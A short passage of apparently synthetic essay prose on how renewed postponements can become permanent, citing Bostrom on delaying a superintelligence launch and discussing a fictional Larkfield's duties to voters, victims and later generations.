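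Even an acceptable delay can become permanent if people keep renewing it. Bostrom describes how this might happen to the launch of superintelligence. Each time the date arrives, the people in charge may have their own reasons to say "not today". Payments into the victims' fund could go the same way if every new parliament put them off for three more years. A vote to postpone should therefore set an end date and make it hard to extend.

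A vote can end the legal duty and whatever Larkfield owes to the voters, but not what it owes to later people. In an emergency, the living could still decide to override the duty to later people. A worldwide assembly would be well suited to weighing the needs of the sick against the risk, once experts had estimated it.
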